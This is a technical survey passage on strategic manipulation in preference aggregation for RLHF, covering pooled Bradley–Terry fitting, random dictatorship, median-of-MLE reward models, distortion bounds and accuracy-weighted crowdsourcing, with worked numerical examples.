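Charges fit best when a few businesses share a fine-tuned model and already expect to pay for it. The provider can write contracts with them and check who they are, which is essential because a group can lower its charge by opening several accounts. Suppose group 1 signs up as two customers, each reporting its true rewards. The model is the same as if group 1 had doubled its report, so the group gets 0.865 before charges. But the provider treats each customer's satisfaction as a benefit to the other, so the group pays only 0.259 in total and keeps 0.606. With three accounts, it pays 0.122 and keeps 0.845. Separate companies with the same interests could also lower their charges by agreeing to inflate their reports.

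Advertising is another natural use, since advertisers already bid for attention. But users don't take part in the auction, so only the KL penalty protects them.

Charging the public for influence over a chatbot would hardly work. Few people would pay to rate its answers, those who did would mostly be people with money to spare, and anyone can open several accounts. Paid labelers expect to receive money rather than pay it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* presents a mechanism that keeps them truthful, and the platform's average loss per round approaches zero over time.

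## One reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons

Most developers collect comparisons from many people, ignore who made which, and fit one Bradley–Terry model to the whole pool, without charging labelers or asking them for reward models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the fitted model settles labelers' disagreements by ranking responses by Borda count, a voting rule that people can manipulate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on pooled comparisons becomes strategy-proof when labels contain no noise. Both results follow from the same equation, and they seem to conflict because they differ in what the model does with the rewards after fitting.

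### Total wins

Suppose labelers compare every pair of responses equally often, and let P(x, y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins. At the best-fitting rewards, every response x satisfies

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x, y),

where both sums run over all the other responses y. If we raise r(x) slightly, the log-likelihood changes in proportion to the right side minus the left side, so the two must be equal at the best fit. The fitted model therefore predicts the correct total of wins for each response.

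The fitted reward model may still get individual pairs wrong. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which three responses form a cycle, each beating the next in two thirds of comparisons. The best fit gives all three the same reward and so predicts an even split for every pair. It still predicts each response's total wins correctly, because each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, which is half overall.

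The left side of the equation is larger for responses with higher rewards, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their total wins. Dividing a response's total wins by the number of responses gives its Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues define it. Their proof assumes that all pairs are equally common and that the reward model can assign any number to each response. The proof also holds when the developer penalizes large rewards.

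If labelers always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda count amounts to its average percentile in the labelers' rankings, so it barely reflects how strongly they prefer one response to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The fitted reward for mentioning the grant is therefore low, although the few students who need it would benefit a great deal.

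Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, no matter how many comparisons there are. The recovered order is correct in some cases, such as when labelers' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response.

Pooling can also combine labels collected under different instructions. In one Anthropic dataset, labelers chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on all the labels. They reduced the 25.1% rate to 13.4% by predicting a distribution of rewards for each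 response and using a value near the bottom of that distribution as its score. If labelers have competing aims, this method could let a small group give a response a low score by consistently voting against it.

### Maximizing and sampling

Suppose three labelers rank A above B above C, and two rank B above A above C. All five always choose the response they prefer. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and both beat C every time. A therefore has 1.6 wins out of a possible 2, B has 1.4 and C has none, so A has the highest fitted reward.

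The two labelers can change this by pretending to rank C above A. B still has 1.4 wins, but A falls to 1.2 and C rises to 0.4. The fitted rewards are then about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first even though A still wins 60% of its comparisons with B.

Whether this lie helps depends on how the developer uses the rewards. The table assumes the two labelers value B at 1, A at 0.3 and C at 0, and shows the expected reward of each.

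| What the model does | Honest labels | C placed above A |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the response with the highest reward | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| Chooses between two responses offered at random | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| Chooses among all three responses | 0.580 | 0.626 |

In the first row, only the order of the rewards matters, as in the limit of training with a very small KL penalty. In this case, pooled fitting acts as a Borda election. The two labelers gain by lying because A loses enough wins to put B ahead.

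The second row is the case Wojtowicz and colleagues study. The model is given two of the three responses and picks x over y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). A labeler's expected reward then depends only on how often the model picks each response overall, and the fit preserves those totals. The lie moves 0.4 wins from A to C and leaves B's total unchanged. Because there are three pairs, the lie lowers the expected reward of each of the two labelers by 0.3 × 0.4/3, or 0.04.

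In the third row, the model gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), as it would after training with λ = 1 from a starting model that gives all three equal probability. Lying helps again, because the probability of B rises from 0.400 to 0.513, which outweighs the 0.109 that now goes to C. The fit preserves the totals for two-way choices, but those totals no longer determine what the labelers get. This limits what the strategy-proofness result implies for chatbots, which choose among a vast number of possible responses to each prompt.

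### The impact vector

Wojtowicz and colleagues state their result for rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features. Each labeler n has a vector of weights θₙ, and the reward of a response is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. A query z consists of a prompt and two responses, and d(z) is the difference between their feature vectors. If the model picks the first response with probability s(z), its impact is

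ψ = average over queries of (s(z) − ½)·d(z).

The impact vector ψ is the average change in each feature when the model chooses instead of a coin flip. The product θₙ·ψ is labeler n's gain over a coin flip. Two models with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for every labeler, even if they answer particular queries differently.

In the example with five labelers, we can treat each response as its own feature. The impact on A, B and C is about (0.200, 0.133, −0.333) with honest labels and (0.067, 0.133, −0.200) with the lie. The two labelers have weights of 0.3, 1 and 0 on these responses, so they get 0.193 more than a coin flip with honest labels and 0.153 more with the lie.

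For a reward model with features, the best fit matches the average of s(z)·d(z) to the same average computed from the labels. If μ(z) is the share of labels on query z that favor the first response, it follows that

ψ = average over queries of (μ(z) − ½)·d(z).

Pooled training is as good for each person as drawing one of each query's labelers at random and giving the answer that labeler would give, mistakes included. The two methods match in average rewards but not on every query, as the circle of three responses shows. The match also requires the training queries to have the same distribution as those the model receives in use.

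### Noise and intensity

Suppose a labeler supplies a fraction w of the labels on every query. On a query where the labeler prefers one response by a gap g and chooses it with probability p, those labels add w·g·(p − ½) to the labeler's reward. This amount increases linearly with p and doesn't depend on what the other labelers do, so the labeler does best by choosing the preferred response every time.

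Honest answers under the Bradley–Terry model are not perfectly consistent, so people can inflate their reported utilities by answering more consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this always benefits the person doing it, and that no finite amount of inflation is best.

Suppose the two groups in the running example each supply half the labels, and the model chooses between two responses offered at random. If both groups answer with Bradley–Terry noise, each gets an expected reward of 0.535. If only group 1 switches to answering with complete consistency, it gets 0.642 and group 2 gets 0.426. Group 2 has the same incentive to switch, and once both have done so, each gets 0.533, exactly what a coin flip would give them.

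The noise had carried some information about how strong people's preferences were. In the Pell Grant example, suppose two students in ten gain 10 from reading about the grant and the other eight lose 1. Always mentioning it would give a total of 12. With Bradley–Terry noise, the two students nearly always vote for the mention, and the other eight vote for it 27% of the time because they barely mind it. As a result, 41.5% of labels favor the mention, and a model that mentions the grant at that rate produces a total of about 5.0. If all ten always vote for the response they prefer, the share falls to 20% and the total to 2.4. In either case, a model that maximizes the fitted reward would never mention the grant.

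When there are many labelers, say a thousand, each gains little by answering more consistently than they honestly would, and so has little reason to do it. If honest answers follow σ(η·g), where a higher η means more consistent choices, complete consistency adds w·g·σ(−η·g) on each query, which is never more than 0.28·w/η. The gain is close to zero when the gap g is tiny, because the choice hardly matters to the labeler, and when g is large, because the labeler was already consistent.

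Some labelers may already be close to noiseless. In a kidney allocation dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people contradicted themselves on only 6.9% of repeated questions. But those questions described patients by five features, and long chatbot answers are harder to compare.

### Voting on each query

When labels are noiseless, each label is a vote for one of two responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of truthful rules for this setting. For each query, the provider fixes a function f that turns the labelers' votes, each +1 or −1, into a number between −1 and 1. The model then picks the first response with probability (1 + f)/2. The function must never decrease when a labeler switches from −1 to +1, and it must equal 1 or −1 when everyone agrees.

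A labeler's expected reward is a sum with one term for each query. An honest vote either moves f in the labeler's preferred direction or leaves it unchanged, so voting honestly makes every term as large as possible, and no labeler can gain by lying. The rule is also unanimous.

The provider can use a majority vote for f, or let cardiologists decide the cardiology queries. Pooled training on noiseless labels averages the votes, weighting each person's vote by how many labels they supplied for that query. If each labeler's weight is the same on every query, the result is a random dictatorship over whole sets of answers. If the weights vary between queries, the rule is still truthful but not a random dictatorship.

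The weights must not depend on what labelers do. If labelers decide how many responses to rate, those who rate more gain influence even when every rating is honest.

A provider can implement these rules with a single reward model instead of a separate one for each labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impact vectors form a convex set, and that each vector in its interior corresponds to exactly one set of reward weights, apart from differences that no query would reveal. A single model can therefore match a rule's impact vector, or come as close as the provider likes if the vector is on the edge of the set.

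### Why Hylland's theorem allows these rules

A majority vote on every query is unanimous and strategy-proof but isn't a random dictatorship. This doesn't contradict Hylland's theorem, which assumes that a labeler could have any utility function over complete sets of answers. Here a labeler's utility is a sum over the queries, so some utility functions are impossible. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out letting a hospital's cardiologists decide the cardiology prompts.

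Two yes-or-no queries have four possible outcomes, and the utilities of yes–yes and no–no must add up to the same number as those of yes–no and no–yes. So nobody can have the utilities that the theorem's proof requires, in which yes–yes and no–no are nearly tied at the top and the other two outcomes are worth one half or less. If yes–yes and no–no are worth 1 and 0.99, the other two must add up to 1.99, and since neither can exceed 1, each is worth at least 0.99.

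Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the larger family of rules to linear rewards, which allow fewer possible preferences. Limiting each choice to two responses is just as important. If the provider has to pick one of three responses to a single prompt, and each response has its own feature, linear rewards allow every possible utility function and Hylland's theorem applies in full. The truthful rules in this section work because they never determine which two responses are on offer.

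### The cost of a random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total reward, whatever fixed weights the provider gives the labelers. The worst cases resemble the Pell Grant example, in which a few people care a great deal and most people mildly want the opposite.

This is partly because they measure rewards relative to a coin flip. Suppose there are two queries and two equally weighted labelers. Labeler 1 prefers yes on both, by 1.1 and 0.9, and labeler 2 prefers no on both, by 0.9 and 1.1. Answering yes to the first and no to the second gives the highest total reward, but it beats a coin flip by only 0.2. A random dictatorship answers each query yes half the time, so it does no better than a coin flip and loses 100% of the possible improvement. Yet each labeler has much more than 0.2 at stake in which of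 them gets their way.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated the loss for four sets of real choices. They fitted a linear reward function to each person's answers, gave everyone equal weight, and compared the total under a random dictatorship with the highest possible total. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the majority's and minority's shares of people on a query.

| Dataset | Loss of total reward | Majority margin |
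|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment (chatbot responses) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue (food donations) | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly wanted the same things and differed in how much they wanted them. Community Alignment, the dataset closest to chatbot training, contains over 200,000 comparisons from five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, and reduced each response to 15 features.

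These losses are far from the worst case, but a quarter of the possible improvement is still a large loss. The percentages also depend on how well the fitted rewards describe people. For Moral Machine, the linear model correctly predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices, and its log loss was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by assigning 50% to every choice. Errors of this size could make people look more opposed than they are and overstate the share of improvement lost. The scale of each person's fitted rewards also depends on how consistent their choices are, so the totals give more weight to consistent people.

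When choices were nearly noiseless, a random dictatorship spread rewards more evenly in all four datasets than either maximizing the total or ordinary pooled training. Some annotators in Community Alignment still did worse than under a coin flip. The provider can prevent this by maximizing the total while guaranteeing each person a minimum reward, which in effect gives more weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. But this again gives people a reason to lie. If the minimum is slightly below the coin-flip level, a person who doubles all their reported rewards halves the loss that the provider may impose on them.

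### Losses with honest labels

Pooled comparisons can produce a poor reward model even if nobody behaves strategically. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how poor by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility that a training method achieves. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each labeler prefers x to y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), so a higher β means more consistent choices.

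If each labeler supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. In the example behind this limit, a small minority values one response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers any of the other responses. The logistic curve flattens for large gaps, so the minority's votes understate how much it cares. With β at 5 and a minority of 1%, the special response can have an average utility of 0.010, compared with 0.004 for the others, and still win exactly half of its comparisons. A method that sees only the labels can't tell which response is special.

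Without a KL limit, maximizing the fitted reward has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most on the order of β². With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. This happens when a response is common in the comparisons but very rare in the starting model. The reward model then closely fits the comparisons that include that response and may rank two other responses in the wrong order. The KL limit keeps the trained model from giving the common response, so it must choose between the two misordered ones.

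An alternative called Nash learning avoids this problem. It looks for a distribution over responses that no other permitted distribution beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit. But it isn't strategy-proof. With noiseless labels and no KL limit, it picks the response that beats every other by majority vote whenever one exists. It is therefore unanimous but not a random dictatorship, so Hylland's theorem applies.

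The best possible guarantee gets worse as β rises. Labelers who answer more consistently to gain influence therefore move training toward the conditions in which comparisons reveal the least about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

A model with low distortion for the whole population may still serve particular groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model's distribution over responses depend on which groups a user belongs to. With enough comparisons, their method achieves the same guarantee as Nash learning for every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random.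 The provider must know each user's groups in training and in use, and the guarantee assumes that users make their comparisons honestly.

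## Taking the median of the labelers' reward models

A provider can also fit a separate reward model to each labeler's comparisons and then combine the models. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one lying labeler can ruin a model trained on the sum of these reward models, and that every method that gives labelers no reason to lie does badly in some cases. They propose taking the median of the reward models instead. Labelers can then gain little by lying if the provider can control each feature of the responses separately.

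Rewards are again linear in d known features, and labeler i has a vector of weights θᵢ. Weight vectors have Euclidean length at most B, and feature vectors have Euclidean length at most L. The provider chooses n comparisons for each labeler to answer. Liars answer as if they had other weights. The provider wants to maximize welfare, which is the labelers' average expected reward.

### A feature nobody cares about

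The attack on summed rewards uses a feature that no one cares about. Suppose there are eleven labelers, two responses X and Y, and B = L = 1.

| | Detail | Product mentions | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Response Y | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Labeler 1's true weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights of each other labeler | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Labeler 1's false weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |

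With honest answers, X has a total reward of 0.990 and Y has 0.1, so the provider trains the model to answer X, and labeler 1 gets a reward of 0. If labeler 1 instead favors whichever response has more headings, Y's reported total rises to 0.995 and Y wins. Labeler 1 now gets 0.1, but the true total falls to 0.1. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number makes this true total as small as we like.

The limit on length doesn't prevent this, because labeler 1's true and false weights both have length 1 and differ only in direction. Y has few product mentions, so an honest weight of 1 on them adds only 0.1 to Y's total, while the same weight on headings adds almost ten times as much.

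The attack also requires that the honest labelers' weight vectors add up to a vector no longer than the liar's. Here the ten honest vectors add up to a vector of length 1. If the provider normalized every labeler's vector to length 1, the ten would easily outvote the liar. But the attack would work again if there were eleven honest labelers, six wanting more detail and five wanting less, because their normalized vectors would also add up to a vector of length 1.

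Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the loss as almost arbitrarily bad. This is true of the share of welfare lost, but the drop in average reward is small when there are many labelers. Their proof uses the sum of the labelers' rewards, although they define welfare as the average. One labeler's lie can change a response's reported total by at most 2BL, so the winning response has a true total within 4BL of the best. With k labelers, the average reward therefore falls by at most 4BL/k.

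A labeler can also gain by lying about features that other people care about. Suppose labeler 1 cares only about feature 1 and labeler 2 only about feature 2, each with weight 1. X has 0.5 of each feature, while Y has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. X wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If labeler 1 claims to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, X's total falls to 0.5, so Y wins and labeler 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

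The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off labeler. If labeler 2 gives both features a weight of 0.5, X is worth 0.5 to each labeler, and Y is worth 0.75 to labeler 1 and 0.375 to labeler 2. The method chooses X. After the lie, X appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, so the method chooses Y.

### The worst case for truthful methods

In a preprint, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the welfare of any strategy-proof method can fall short of the best model's by at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where each labeler's favorite response is worth 1. No such method can therefore guarantee more than 1/k of the best welfare, even with unlimited data.

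For methods that don't use chance, the proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Each response has its own feature, so labelers can rank the responses in any order. They value their favorite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A truthful method must then be a dictatorship or only ever choose between two responses. Suppose labeler 1 of k is the dictator and likes X best with Y just behind, while everyone else likes Y best and X least. The method chooses X, with an average reward of about 1/k, when Y would give almost 1. If the method can only choose between two responses, the average reward is close to 0 when everyone's top two are other responses.

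A language model's responses are partly random, so the proof needs a second part. The proof cites Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) but describes truthful rules as mixtures of dictatorships and rules limited to two responses. Gibbard's mixtures contain unilateral rules, which depend on only one voter but, unlike dictatorships, don't have to choose that voter's favorite response.

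This difference matters in the proof's own example, where every labeler has a different favorite and all share a second choice worth almost 1. Suppose the provider picks one of ten labelers at random, then picks one of that labeler's top two responses at random. No labeler can gain by lying. The shared response is chosen half the time, and the average reward is about 0.55, far above the supposed limit of 0.1.

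We also can't simply substitute another of the theorems. Lederer notes that Gibbard's 1977 theorem assumes honesty is best for all utility functions. This proof assigns only one utility function to each ranking. Hylland's theorem requires unanimity, which the lower bound doesn't assume. The 1978 theorem allows utilities but assumes that participants have finitely many strategies, whereas these labelers can adopt any of infinitely many reward functions.

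The limit of 1/k can be proved without these theorems. Suppose there are at least k responses, and each labeler values a different one at a tiny ε and the rest at 0. The probabilities of these k responses add up to at most 1, so at least one response has probability at most 1/k. Now suppose the labeler who likes that response values it at 1 instead. Under a strategy-proof rule, changing the scale of a labeler's rewards can't change that labeler's own expected reward, so the probability stays the same. The best possible total reward is now 1, and the rule achieves at most 1/k + ε.

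A random dictatorship with equal weights reaches this limit when no reward is negative, because each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting a response they like at least as much as the one with the highest total reward.

The scale argument doesn't prove the larger loss of (k − 1)/k in average reward, because only one labeler in it cares much about the result. For rules that use only rankings, we can repair the original proof by giving every labeler 100 nearly tied favorites. The lists share only one response, which is last on each. A truthful rule based on a single ballot can't favor that response over the 99 above it, so it picks that response at most 1% of the time. Rules limited to two responses barely change this when there are enough responses. The average reward is then at most about 0.01 + 1/k, compared with almost 1 for the shared response, and longer lists reduce the 0.01 further.

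The argument for the 1/k limit requires at least as many responses as labelers, so the limit doesn't contradict the truthful rules whose guarantees depend on the number of responses. If 1,000 labelers choose among three responses, picking one at random guarantees a third of the best total rather than a thousandth. The stronger guarantees of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also assume that each labeler's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, which excludes labelers whose utilities differ by only ε. A language model has more than enough possible responses for the limit to apply, but a provider that first narrows them to a short list may do better.

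### Means and medians

The median is useful because a labeler can't move it by exaggerating. Suppose five labelers give citations different weights, and the provider wants more citations if the combined weight is positive and fewer if it is negative. If the last labeler exaggerates their weight, the median stays the same.

| Reported weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.6 (honest) | −0.12 | −0.2 |
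| −0.9, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 3 | 0.36 | −0.2 |
| −0.9, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 100 | 19.76 | −0.2 |

The mean changes sign as soon as the last labeler reports more than 1.2. The median stays at −0.2 however large the report is, because the labeler's report was already above it. This labeler can move the median only by reporting a number below −0.2, which would lower it.

Taking a separate median for each feature also defeats the attack with headings. Ten labelers give headings a weight of 0 and one gives them 1, so the median is 0. The median weights are 0.1 for detail and 0 for the other two features, so X wins. Labeler 1's sincere interest in product mentions has no effect either.

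### The algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the weight vector that makes a labeler's recorded answers most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a weight vector to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set of weight vectors that are also plausible given the data. Its radius is roughly √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where δ is the accepted probability of error. The set is wider in directions where the compared responses differed little.
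3. Choose one vector from each labeler's set and take the median of each feature's weight. Repeat this for every possible choice to obtain a set of median vectors.
4. For each model the provider could train, find its lowest reward under any of these median vectors.
5. Train the model for which this lowest reward is highest.

The last two steps are pessimistic, which keeps the provider from choosing a model that looks good only because the comparisons contained little information about it. With a single feature that can range from −1 to 1, the model sets the feature to 1 if all the possible medians are positive and to −1 if all are negative. If some are positive and some are negative, the model keeps the feature's average at 0.

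### Features the provider can set separately

The method's guarantees assume that the achievable feature averages form a box. If every feature can range from −1 to 1, for example, there must be a model for every combination of averages in that range. The provider can then choose the best average for each feature without affecting the others.

Suppose first that the provider knows everyone's reported weights exactly. The best model sets a feature to 1 if its median reported weight is positive and to −1 if the median is negative. A labeler whose true weight is positive wants the feature set to 1. If the median is positive, it already is. If the median is negative, raising a positive report leaves the median unchanged, and switching to a negative report can't make it positive. The same reasoning applies to negative weights, so reporting honestly is optimal for every feature, whatever the other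 labelers report.

With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature, much like the majority votes on each query. The box is also why the lower bound doesn't apply. In the proof of that bound, each response has its own feature, so the feature averages are probabilities that must add up to 1, and a model can't raise them all at once.

Without the box, lying can pay even if there is no estimation error. Suppose three labelers value responses A, B and C as follows:

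| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

B has the highest median, so labeler 1 gets 0.6. If labeler 1 reports 0 for B, the median for B falls to 0, A wins and labeler 1 gets 1.

A hard limit on KL divergence also breaks the assumption. When the limit is small, the achievable averages form roughly an ellipse around the starting model, so a larger change in one feature leaves less room to change another. Suppose the ellipse is a circle, and three labelers have weights of (1, 1), (1.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1) for two features. The medians are 1 and 0.2, so the model changes the first feature five times as much as the second. The first labeler wants equal changes and can get them by reporting a weight of 0.2 for the first feature, which lowers that feature's median to 0.2. This raises the labeler's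 gain over the starting model by 20%.

Many natural features are linked in this way. For example, a response can't be both very short and very detailed. The box assumption is therefore strong for language models, although it may be reasonable for a few traits that the provider can adjust independently, such as formality and the use of examples.

### Lying when the estimates are noisy

Even with the box, labelers can gain a little because the provider has to estimate their weights. Suppose a labeler's true weight on a feature is 0.1, and the labeler answers 100 comparisons in which only one response has that feature. An honest labeler picks that response 52.5% of the time on average. But in about 27% of samples, the labeler picks it less than half the time, and the estimated weight has the wrong sign. The labeler can prevent this error by always choosing the response with the feature.

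The labeler has little to gain here because the feature matters little to them. A labeler with a large weight seldom needs to worry about the sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a labeler's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κᵢ·√((d + log(k/δ))/n).

The number κᵢ measures how well labeler i's comparisons cover the changes any available model might make. Suppose there is one feature, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the two responses differ by one unit in every comparison, κᵢ is 1. If they differ by one unit in only 1% of comparisons and are the same in the rest, κᵢ is 10, and the provider needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Labelers can't change κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs the provider chose, not on the answers.

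This guarantee requires data that cover every available model, because the other labelers' reports could lead to any of them. Such guarantees usually require good data only about the best model. If a labeler can assume that the others are honest, the data need only cover the model that honest reports produce.

The constant can be large because it contains the factor 2 + exp(BL) + exp(−BL), which is about 5 when BL is 1 but about 150 when BL is 5. When a labeler has strong preferences, they give nearly always the same answer to a given comparison, which makes their exact weights hard to estimate.

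Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the remaining lies are mostly harmless. Labelers have a reason to exaggerate the size of a weight but not to reverse its sign, and the exaggeration helps the provider identify the sign correctly. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe their own result for noiseless labels as complementary, since labelers there can lie only about which response they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

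*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also allows a limited gain from lying. In its model, each group cares only about the probability of its favorite response. A group still does best by naming its true favorite, and the method limits how much it can gain in equilibrium by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

### Minorities with strong preferences

The median method also has a welfare guarantee. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, its average reward falls short of the best by at most a constant times

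√(d·log(k/δ)/k) + k·c·√((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best model, using the labeler with the worst data. The first term is for using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second is for estimation error. They conclude that the method converges to the best model with enough labelers and enough comparisons from each.

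The first term depends on a lemma that the median of many labelers' weights is close to their mean. This holds for symmetric distributions but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, where two students in ten gain 10 and the rest lose 1, the mean weight is 1.2 and the median is −1. Asking a thousand students with the same mix of preferences changes neither number. Responses chosen by the median method therefore never include the grant, although mentioning it would raise welfare.

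The median gives the same result whether the two students gain 10 or 10,000. It ignores how far people's weights lie from the middle, which stops them from exaggerating but also discards the only evidence of how much a minority cares. The guarantee needs another term for the gap between the population's mean and median, and adding labelers can't reduce that gap.

The second term, by contrast, may be too pessimistic. Because of the factor k, if there were ten times as many labelers, each would have to answer about 100 times as many comparisons to keep this term constant. The proof changes one labeler's estimate at a time and adds up the possible effects on the median. But if every estimate of a weight is within 0.1 of the truth, the median is also within 0.1 of the true median, however many labelers there are. When there are few features, the provider probably needs far less data than the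 formula implies.

### How far strategic voters move an average

The median can be far from the mean even when reports are honest, so a manipulated average might do less harm than the median. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) compares the two for votes on a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget that goes to one project. Each voter has an ideal number and prefers outcomes closer to it on either side. The outcome is the average of the votes.

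In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal is above the result votes 1 and everyone whose ideal is below it votes 0. Suppose five voters have ideals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The last two vote 1 and the others vote 0, so the result is 0.4. The average of their ideals is 0.42 and the median is 0.3. Exaggerations in opposite directions largely cancel because nobody can vote outside the range.

For large populations with an average ideal of μ, Renault and Trannoy prove that the result of averaging lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. If μ is 0.5, this range is 0.29 to 0.71, so lying moves the result at most about 0.21 from the true average. The median could be anywhere from 0 to 1 for the same μ. Whenever μ is between 0.25 and 0.75, the range of possible results for averaging lies inside the range for the median.

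Outside that interval, neither method is always better, and the median can be better inside it too. In one of their examples, 60% of voters have ideals spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the rest have an ideal of exactly 0.4. The true average is 0.28, and the median, at about 0.33, is closer to it than the 0.4 that strategic averaging gives. Voters who want 0.4 have more room to exaggerate upward than the others have to exaggerate downward, because reports can't go below 0.

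Real voters may exaggerate less than the theory predicts. Renault and Trannoy cite an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people misrepresented their preferences only moderately, and the result fell between those predicted for honest and strategic voting. But French firms that could divide a training tax among several schools typically gave it all to one, as the theory suggests.

These results depend on the bounded scale, so they don't apply to summed reward weights, where one labeler can report 100. But a provider could get bounded answers by asking people directly how often the model should do something. In the Pell Grant example, two students in ten would answer "always" and eight "never". Nobody could gain by lying, and the model would mention the grant 20% of the time, as it would with noiseless votes, whereas under the median it would never mention it.

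### Weights based on accuracy

When comparisons have correct answers, the provider can reward accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* studies workers who report on things such as traffic. In each round, workers state how likely it is that one of two responses is correct. The platform trains on a weighted average of their reports, learns the truth later from sources such as road sensors, and multiplies each worker's weight by

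1 − α·(average squared error),

where α sets how quickly the weights change. Suppose a worker thinks the first response is correct with probability 0.6. An honest report has an expected squared error of 0.24. Reporting 0.8 raises this to 0.28 and reporting 1 raises it to 0.4, so a worker who wants as much weight as possible should be honest.

The worker's best report depends on the exact formula for updating weights. Hedge, a common alternative, multiplies the weight by exp(−η·error), where η plays the role of α. With η at 1, the same worker would maximize their expected weight by reporting about 0.68, because the exponential makes it worth risking a larger error for the chance of a very small one.

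The median does poorly here. If one worker is always right and two always report 0.5, the median is always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 in every round. The weighted scheme gradually shifts influence to the accurate worker. Over T rounds with N workers, its total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3·√(T·ln(N)/2). With 50 workers and 100 rounds, this bound is 0.42 per round, which is useless because always reporting 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.042 per round.

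Newcomers can also catch up with established workers. Suppose there are 50 workers and 10,000 rounds, and a newcomer starts with a tenth of another worker's weight but has an expected squared error 0.1 lower. The newcomer's expected weight overtakes the other worker's within about 1,235 rounds.

The scheme works because the workers want influence for its own sake and the platform eventually learns the truth. A worker who cared about the model's answers could gain weight by reporting accurately on traffic, then use that weight to lie about a question that mattered more to them. When labelers disagree about whether a response should be terse or exhaustive, the platform has no correct answer to measure their errors against.
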